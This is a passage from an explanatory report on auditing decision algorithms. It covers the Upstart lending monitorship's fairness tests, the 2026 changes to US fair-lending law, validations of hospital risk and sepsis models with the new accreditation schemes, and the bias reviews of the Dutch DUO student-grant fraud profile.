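To compare prices, the monitor divided the gap between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely all the rates vary. It treated a result above 0.30 as important. No group exceeded that, and the parties announced in a joint press release (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2021) that there were no significant price disparities. However, the detailed report shows that Black, Hispanic and female applicants all had somewhat worse rates. As an invented example, if Black applicants' offers averaged 22 per cent, white applicants' averaged 20 per cent and the standard deviation was 8 points, the result would be 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.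 The model would pass, although the gap would cost a borrower about $200 a year on a $10,000 debt. Because the agreement kept the real averages secret, readers cannot judge how much the actual gap mattered.

### The search for proxies

Relman Colfax defined a close proxy as a variable that improves a model's predictions solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. A small geographic area is the usual example, since American neighbourhoods are so segregated. Using a close proxy counts as disparate treatment, which a lender generally cannot excuse by showing that the variable is good for business.

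To check whether Upstart's variables contained a proxy for race, the team trained two simpler models to predict race from them and compared the results with guesses based only on the size of each group. It measured both with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of a group's members and wrongly includes fewer others. The team repeated the test for sex and age in the third report.

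| Trait to predict | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The variables helped little in predicting race and somewhat more in predicting sex. The monitor concluded that the gain for sex was insubstantial, which was a matter of judgement. It then scored each variable separately for predictive power, with 0.3 as the level that would call for closer study. Every variable scored below 0.1 for race and below 0.3 for sex.

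Age was different, as one would expect when a model uses the year an applicant graduated. But a variable can reveal age and still be useful for other reasons. To check, the team trained Upstart's model only on borrowers under 62, with and without the suspect variables, and then did the same with older borrowers. If the variables only separated old from young, removing them would have made no difference within either group. Removing them made a small but statistically significant difference, so they were not acting solely as proxies for age. The monitor still advised Upstart to blur some of them further. A lender can blur a variable by capping it, for instance by recording any account older than ten years as ten years old.

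The monitor said it could not rule out proxies, because a machine-learning model combines variables in ways the team could not observe. Suppose half of all Black applicants and half of all white applicants rent their homes, and half of each group have a store card. Neither fact alone reveals an applicant's race. But if the Black applicants with cards are all renters and the white applicants with cards are all owners, the two facts together reveal it perfectly. The random forest in the table can find combinations like this, so its poor score for race is some reassurance, but it cannot show which combinations Upstart's own model had formed. The team also had only estimates of applicants' race, and errors in those estimates would make a real proxy harder to detect.

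### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Because approvals for Black applicants had fallen below the threshold, the monitor looked for another model that would serve Upstart's business with a smaller racial gap in approvals. It assumed, without testing, that the existing model met a legitimate need. Software tried many subsets of Upstart's variables and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. Estimates of applicants' race guided the search, but the models did not use them.

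The monitor would not recommend an alternative that performed meaningfully worse, created an important new disparity for another group or worsened an existing one. In one of its hypothetical cases, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without the monitor's 0.90 threshold, the trivial drop for women could rule out this alternative.

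Upstart judges its models by a confidential measure of error that covers both default and early repayment. The monitor divided past borrowers into five batches, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested the model on every batch. From the spread of the five results, it calculated that the model's average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way with 68 per cent probability, and by 20 points with 95 per cent probability. It chose the narrower range as its limit and looked closely at two candidate models.

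| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Model 4, which was outside the limit, rejected fewer people who would have repaid but approved more who would default. Model 2 was within the limit and predicted default as well as the existing model. This answers one common objection to such alternatives, that they harm the people they are meant to help by giving them loans they cannot repay.

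The profit figures, which seem to be a strong argument against both, rest on the assumption that the existing model's forecasts are exactly right. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted least. Upstart also has repayment records only for people who received loans, so if its model wrongly rejects a reliable applicant, the mistake never appears in the data.

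The monitor also checked whether small differences in error persist over time. It trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018, then tested both on loans from early 2019. The alternative had been 8.9 points worse on the earlier loans, but it was only 0.4 points worse on the new ones and beat the baseline in two of five batches. This is suggestive evidence at best. The team had used later data to decide which variables to drop from the alternative, which may have affected the result.

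Relman Colfax concluded that Model 2 would probably have been viable and that the firm would likely have recommended it. But by the time the monitor finished its analysis, Upstart had replaced the lending model that Model 2 improved on, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models.

### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

Upstart accepted most of that method but rejected the test for whether an alternative is accurate enough. An invented example shows why the two sides could disagree about the same results.

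| Test batch | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 184 | 4 |
| 2 | 190 | 196 | 6 |
| 3 | 200 | 205 | 5 |
| 4 | 210 | 217 | 7 |
| 5 | 220 | 223 | 3 |
| Average | 200 | 205 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.7 |

The standard error measures how uncertain an average is. It equals the standard deviation of the five results divided by √5. The existing model's likely range is 200 ± 7.1, or about 193 to 207, and the alternative's is about 198 to 212. The alternative is acceptable under the monitor's test because its average of 205 lies within the existing model's range.

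Upstart compared the models batch by batch. Some batches contain borrowers who are harder to predict, which raises both models' errors. Subtracting one error from the other removes that effect. The remaining difference is 5 ± 0.7, about seven standard errors from zero. The alternative is worse in every batch, so Upstart would reject it.

Upstart argued that its business depends on making its predictions as accurate as possible. It relies on outside lenders and investors, rather than mainly on deposits as a bank does, and they can take their money elsewhere if loans perform worse than promised. The company said the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably less accurate.

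Relman Colfax replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. When Upstart puts a model into use, it accepts that the error may be several points higher than the average, so it can hardly call an alternative within that range useless. The firm pointed to CFPB guidance then in force, under which the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some other lenders already tolerate a 5 per cent drop in a standard measure of accuracy. Developers tune the existing model for the best score on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. In the final report the firm warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". It conceded that a court might agree with Upstart.

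Upstart had the better method for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor asked the more relevant legal question, whether the loss of accuracy matters, but its range does not measure that very well. The range's width depends partly on how much testing the auditor does. With the 15 batches Upstart uses, it would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, although Upstart's business needs would have been the same. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, and Model 2 would have passed with either range. A limit stated in lost profit, or based on the drops in accuracy that a lender already tolerates elsewhere, would be easier to defend.

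### What Upstart changed

By March 2024 Upstart had improved the tests it runs before every model update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and the monitor's proxy tests, and blurred its age-related variables further. It had also developed a technique for finding fairer models, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and helps correct them. But Upstart planned to use it mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost, and the monitor never checked how well it worked.

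Upstart also proposed a special-purpose credit programme that would have offered lower rates in disadvantaged areas. The law allows such programmes for groups who have trouble getting credit. The monitor and the two groups declined to collaborate on the programme or endorse it, and did not say whether they thought it was a good idea.

Upstart declined to adopt the recommendation on the disputed test, despite its promise in 2020 to adopt recommendations, and the monitoring then ended. Upstart says its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this, and its final report contains no figure showing that Black applicants' chances of approval had improved. The clearest gains were in Upstart's procedures and in public knowledge of how to test a credit model. Other companies have since used the reports to improve their checks.

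### US fair-lending law in 2026

The monitor's search for alternatives relied on disparate impact, the idea that a lender can break the law through unequal effects alone. In April 2026 the CFPB removed that idea from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new text, under which the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The change took effect on 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the regulator of national banks has also deleted disparate impact from its guidance. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August.

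Disparate treatment is still illegal, so lenders have a reason under federal law to look for proxies. But they no longer have a clear federal duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives when they make ordinary personal loans. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes that home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as allowing claims based on unequal effects. The new rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes.

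Two lawsuits aim to overturn the rule, and both involve participants in the Upstart monitoring. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists BLDS, Siskin's firm, as a plaintiff in the first. The Legal Defense Fund represents the plaintiffs in the second, which Rouzer announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). According to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog, and the court's conservative majority may well decide that the act never allowed such claims.

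Some states are strengthening fair-lending enforcement as the federal government retreats. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging that its automated lending decisions put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. One disputed variable was the average default rate at an applicant's college. Senators had criticised Upstart for using the same kind of information about other students. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair effects. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California legislators passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement.

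New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. That objection could also apply to the method used at Upstart, since the team used estimated race to choose between models. Relman Colfax would answer that the chosen model still applies the same criteria to everyone and is not given an applicant's race.

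In 2024 Relman Colfax called the monitorship unique for the amount of data Upstart had made available, and suspected that many other companies would have refused. Lenders now have even less reason to agree to such monitoring. In 2020 the two groups could promise not to sue Upstart over unequal effects, but the revised federal rule makes that promise much less valuable to a company that makes personal loans.

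## Hospital algorithms: outside studies and voluntary accreditation

Upstart had no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, but hospitals have better evidence. When an algorithm passes over a patient, the hospital still records that patient's later illnesses, blood tests and diagnoses. Outside researchers have used these records to test two widely used American algorithms and found serious faults in both.

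### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes for people with chronic illnesses. Patients in them get access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care appointments, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to identify the patients who need help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms. The study used data on 49,618 primary-care patients at an academic hospital, about 12 per cent of them Black, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The AI Incident Database, which reprints Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), lists the case under Optum, a large health-services company.

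The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 per cent for the programme. The score was a forecast of how much the patient's care would cost, made without using race. Sick people generally cost more, but cost understates Black patients' need because they have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on white patients who are just as ill.

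Here is an invented example with eight patients and four places on the programme.

| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost of a white patient | Yearly cost of a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $15,000 | $9,600 |
| 5 | $12,500 | $8,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $6,400 |
| 3 | $7,500 | $4,800 |

A model that forecasts these costs perfectly gives three places to white patients and one to the Black patient with six conditions. A white patient with four conditions gets a place, while the Black patient with five does not. If the hospital chose by illness, each group would get two places.

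The fault lies in the developers' choice to predict cost. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the bills would find nothing wrong, because the model predicts cost accurately for both groups. A search for variables that stand in for race, like the one Relman Colfax made at Upstart, could easily miss the problem too.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the score with patients' medical records, which included diagnoses and signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers did not need to examine the algorithm's inner workings, so the study was close to a black-box test, with unusually good data on what the score was supposed to measure.

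The researchers' best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They calculated this with a simulation that moved places from healthier white patients to sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. A working replacement would probably change the share by less. The researchers also trained their own models. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top-scoring 3 per cent in the model that predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent in the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

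After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is one of the few cases in which a developer confirmed an outsider's finding on its own data and helped to look for a remedy. However, the reduction was measured using an experimental version's scores, and the study appeared too early to show how many more Black patients hospitals went on to enrol.

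### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells records software that 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The software can include a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

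*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. An external validation tests a model on data from places or people its developers did not use to build it. The study measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

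The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three patients without it score 6, 3 and 2. Matching each patient who has sepsis with each patient who does not gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

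A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. The results at Michigan with an alert at 6 or above were as follows.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the alarm catches, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, 843 of 6,971, or 12 per cent. Staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. This alert burden matters because doctors and nurses who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

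An alert is most useful when staff have not yet noticed the problem. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had alerts on about 38 stays for every patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains how an alarm this weak could run in hundreds of hospitals without anybody noticing. A doctor sees alarms one patient at a time and cannot tell how the model performs across thousands of patients. To find out, somebody has to collect the scores, including the low ones that set off no alarm, and compare them with what later happened to the patients.

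### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic's developers identified cases from bills, although hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently. They dated the start of a case from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A model built this way can be credited with "predicting" sepsis in a patient whose doctor already suspects it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, applies, and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened.

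Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team willing to accept more false alarms to catch more cases, and had not tuned the model to the hospital first. The threshold complaint has some force against the alert figures, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases the alarm already missed, and the complaint doesn't apply to the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The tuning complaint is better, because local tuning can improve the scores themselves.

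Studies elsewhere gave widely varying results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published AUCs for the original model range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). A range this wide means that a hospital could not rely on Epic's figure or anyone else's, whereas the bad result from Michigan alone could have been a local oddity.

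### The revised alarm

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new version uses a more flexible model, trains on each hospital's own data and learns from a standard clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address the main criticisms of the original, which suggests the outside studies had some influence, though other pressures may have contributed too.

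*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. At each system, the researchers set the threshold so that the alarm would catch 60 per cent of the cases it had a chance to predict.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
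|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at all four health systems and at every threshold. The old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's staff had told the researchers in an online meeting that the company's own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures roughly agree with the researchers'.

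A higher AUC does not guarantee that a larger share of alerts will be correct. MetroHealth has the highest AUC in the table, yet a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. Among 1,000 patients in Oregon, about 64 have sepsis. The alarm catches 38 of them and raises about 112 false alarms, so about one alert in four is correct. Among 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, only 18 have sepsis. The alarm catches 11 of them and raises about 40 false alarms, so about one alert in five is correct. An auditor who reports only the AUC leaves out the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a nurse on the ward most needs to know.

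The thresholds differ even more. A score of 14 at Michigan gives the same sensitivity as a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected or give its staff far too many alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. They also suggest silencing repeat alerts for each patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

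Several features of the study may make the model look better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm caught 60 per cent of the rest, or about 42 per cent of all cases there. The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help to create the case it predicted. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which is some evidence against this effect. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own data, so the study does not cover the untuned version.

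The researchers checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found none beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. They did not test whether patients fared better, though such tests are possible. In a randomised trial they cite, emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw a sepsis warning. Whether an alarm helps may therefore depend on how well staff respond to it as well as on how accurate it is.

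By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, by Epic's count. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### How many hospitals check

A hospital that buys a model can run a test like Michigan's on its own records. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to find out how many do. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models, and most of those got models from their records-software supplier. Among hospitals with models, 61 per cent said they had checked them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent said they had checked for bias.

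Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and one that briefly reviewed a few months of alerts could answer yes as truthfully as one that repeated the Michigan study. The share that tested thoroughly is therefore probably lower, though more hospitals may have started checking since 2023. The survey also found that hospitals with healthier finances and those in larger systems were more likely to check. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study all have researchers who can do this work, but a small rural hospital may have none.

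### Certificates for hospitals

In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits American hospitals, partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to set standards for the use of AI in hospitals. Accreditation here means approval of the hospital itself, whereas in most industries it means recognition that a body is competent to issue certificates. The partners said they would reach more than 80 per cent of US health care organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025).

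CHAI had earlier promoted a different plan, a national network of "assurance laboratories". These independent laboratories, several of them probably at large health systems, would have tested developers' models on patient data and shared the results. External validation would have become a routine service, and a hospital without researchers could have looked up how a sepsis alarm had performed elsewhere. Some Republican members of Congress and smaller companies objected that the large technology companies and hospitals among CHAI's members might end up judging their competitors.

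In September 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI issued their partnership's first product, guidance for hospitals titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It asks hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, protect patients' data, train staff and tell patients when AI directly affects their care. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they will tune or test it on patients like the hospital's own. Hospitals should then keep checking the tool's performance, most often when it informs treatment decisions. The guidance also encourages them to report AI-related safety problems confidentially to an independent body, which could spot patterns across hospitals without revealing where each problem happened. It says voluntary reporting avoids a "stifling regulatory burden".

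This is good advice, and a hospital that followed it would have had a fair chance of noticing the faults in Epic's first alarm. But the guidance says its purpose is not to "validate the effectiveness of AI tools themselves".

In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certificate. Its standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and openness and training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any health care organisation may apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it. A few days earlier, CHAI published more detailed playbooks that more than 100 health care organisations helped to write, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

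The certificate covers the organisation, not any particular product. Assessors review procedures and leave any testing to the hospital. The Joint Commission earns most of its income from the organisations it assesses, as New York's bias auditors do, while members' dues support CHAI. A patient can learn that a hospital holds the certificate but cannot learn from it how often the hospital's sepsis alarm is wrong, because the assessors do not measure the alarm's errors.

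Hackensack Meridian Health, a large hospital group in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn the accreditation. Its July announcement (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026) describes a review of how the group manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, openness and staff training.

URAC, another American accreditor, has a competing scheme. In April 2025 it said that its accreditation for health care AI was on schedule for the third quarter of that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). URAC offers one track for developers of AI and another for organisations that use it, so it covers vendors, which the Joint Commission's certificate does not. Applicants pay for the assessment. URAC, too, assesses how an organisation manages its AI and does not run the model on patients' records.

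No published study shows that either scheme has made a hospital's AI more accurate or changed patient outcomes. Both schemes are very new, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean they have failed. Their effects will also be hard to measure, because hospitals volunteer for certification and the first to do so are likely to be those that already check their models carefully. A simple comparison with other hospitals would therefore overstate the benefit of certification. A fairer test would measure the same alarms in the same hospitals before and after certification, and compare the change with that in hospitals still waiting for an assessment.

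### What developers must disclose

Hospitals and accreditors both depend on what developers tell them. From January 2025, federal rules required the makers of certified records software to supply a "model card" with 31 facts about each predictive tool they offered. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, the data behind it, how the developer validated it, its performance and its known risks. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. Certification was voluntary for them in principle, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

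These requirements end on 28 December 2026, less than two years after they began. In late October the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs the certification programme, issued a final rule known as HTI-5. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office (GAO), gives the effective date. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had first proposed to remove 34, but both the proposal and the final rule dropped the model card.

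According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already cover algorithms' safety and fairness. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. ONC adds in the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

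A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the model card. Some pointed out that its main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose which tools to buy and monitor their performance, not doctors at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason for removing it. The Michigan researchers could show that Epic's alarm performed worse than claimed partly because Epic had given a figure to compare it with. But a model card contains the developer's own account, and Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 would have looked respectable on one.

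The other rules that ONC relies on leave gaps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device, whereas in the European Union outside bodies review many devices. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2 per cent of those it cleared. Many of the prediction tools inside records software do not count as devices at all. For those, Nonalgorithmic concludes, the only federal protection left is the rule against discrimination in health care. That rule puts the duty on hospitals, which will now have less information to carry it out.

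Medicare found problems when it checked its own trial of AI. In six states, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and they are paid partly from the savings on refusals. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests. Clinicians who reviewed the cases raised that to 84 per cent, approving 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Within three months Medicare had sent demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong refusals. Medicare did not announce this, and the public found out in October 2026 only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for the records.

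The same month, groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. HTI-5 instead shifts the work of testing tools in records software to providers. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A large health system may be able to insist on that, but a small hospital that depends on one supplier for all its records has much less bargaining power.

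## Student grants in the Netherlands and exam grades in England

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a scoring formula to help choose which students to investigate for fraud. Students with a non-European background received far more than their share of home visits. DUO held no data on the migration background of the students it checked, whereas American hospitals recorded each patient's race, which allowed researchers to test their algorithms for racial bias.

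### How the risk profile worked

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. Some claim the larger grant while still living with their parents, and DUO used a risk profile to look for them. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias", gives the formula, which produced a score between 0 and 180:

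risk score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃)

*R*₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. *R*₂ comes from a table of age and distance to the parents' address, and is generally higher for younger students and for those who live near their parents. *R*₃ is a correction based on the student's age in different records and the time since the student left home. If *R*₂ and *R*₃ add up to 50, a student at the lowest vocational levels scores 60 and a student at a research university scores 40.

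This was a fixed set of rules, with no machine learning. DUO's staff then went through regional lists, roughly from highest score to lowest, and decided who would get a home visit. They could see each student's name and address. They had instructions to skip student houses and look closely at students who lived near their parents or with relatives. Contractors made the visits. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

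Two of the formula's factors are proxies for origin, although origin itself is not a factor. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 22 per cent of the students with this grant in 2014 had a non-European background (they or a parent were born outside Europe). The share was 63 per cent at the lowest vocational levels, compared with 13 per cent at research universities. It was over 40 per cent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 per cent among those more than 50 kilometres away. A formula that adds points for vocational training and for living near parents therefore adds them disproportionately to this group. Age only partly offset these two effects: students with a non-European background were older on average, and the formula treated older students as less risky.

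### Who ordered the reviews

In June 2023 the Dutch news organisations Investico, NOS op 3 and Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau published an investigation of DUO's checks. Lawyers had told them that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO had a migration background. The figure was hard to ignore, though it could not measure the bias because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had been required to stop using the profile straight after the reports appeared. No outside reviewer had started work by then.

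The education ministry hired the consultancy PwC to examine the whole system of checks. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation, to study the profile and measure bias. Both reviewers therefore worked for an organisation whose conduct was in question. They also depended on DUO for data, and DUO initially sent both incorrect figures. Algorithm Audit had already published one version of its report when it learned that data supposedly from January 2014 and January 2019 included earlier records.

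Algorithm Audit received about 125 documents from DUO, held two workshops with staff, and found no sign that anyone at DUO had been aware of a risk of indirect discrimination. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) drew on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents, some of which suggest otherwise. According to a document from February 2010, when officials were still designing the checks, the selection mainly picked out vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A handover document from that June included a remark that misuse seemed more common among minorities, but the remark was missing from the next version three weeks later. In 2022 DUO told the minister that it saw no sign of nationality-based criteria but that a third party ought to investigate, and PwC found no evidence that such an investigation took place.

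The selection criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, journalists, lawyers or the government's internal auditors had warned DUO about them in the early years. PwC found that only two objections or appeals raised profiling in eleven years. DUO handled them on paper, which made patterns hard to spot. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) criticises the lack of a judicial investigation into discrimination.

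### Measuring a trait that DUO did not record

PwC used neighbourhoods as a substitute for students' migration background. It looked up the share of residents with a migration background in each student's postcode area, then compared students from areas where the share was at least 40 per cent with everyone else. About a quarter of the students lived in such areas.

PwC then applied the four-fifths rule. Because a home visit is a burden rather than a benefit, it divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's. If DUO selected 4 per cent of students in the high-migration areas and 2 per cent elsewhere, the ratio would be 0.50, below the limit of 0.80. Selection by DUO's staff failed this test in every year PwC examined, and the automated scoring failed it in 2014, 2017 and 2022. PwC also used t-tests, which check whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance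 would normally produce. The differences were statistically significant for the scoring and for the staff's selection, but not for the outcomes of the home visits. PwC called bias "likely" but made no stronger claim, because it had only approximated students' backgrounds.

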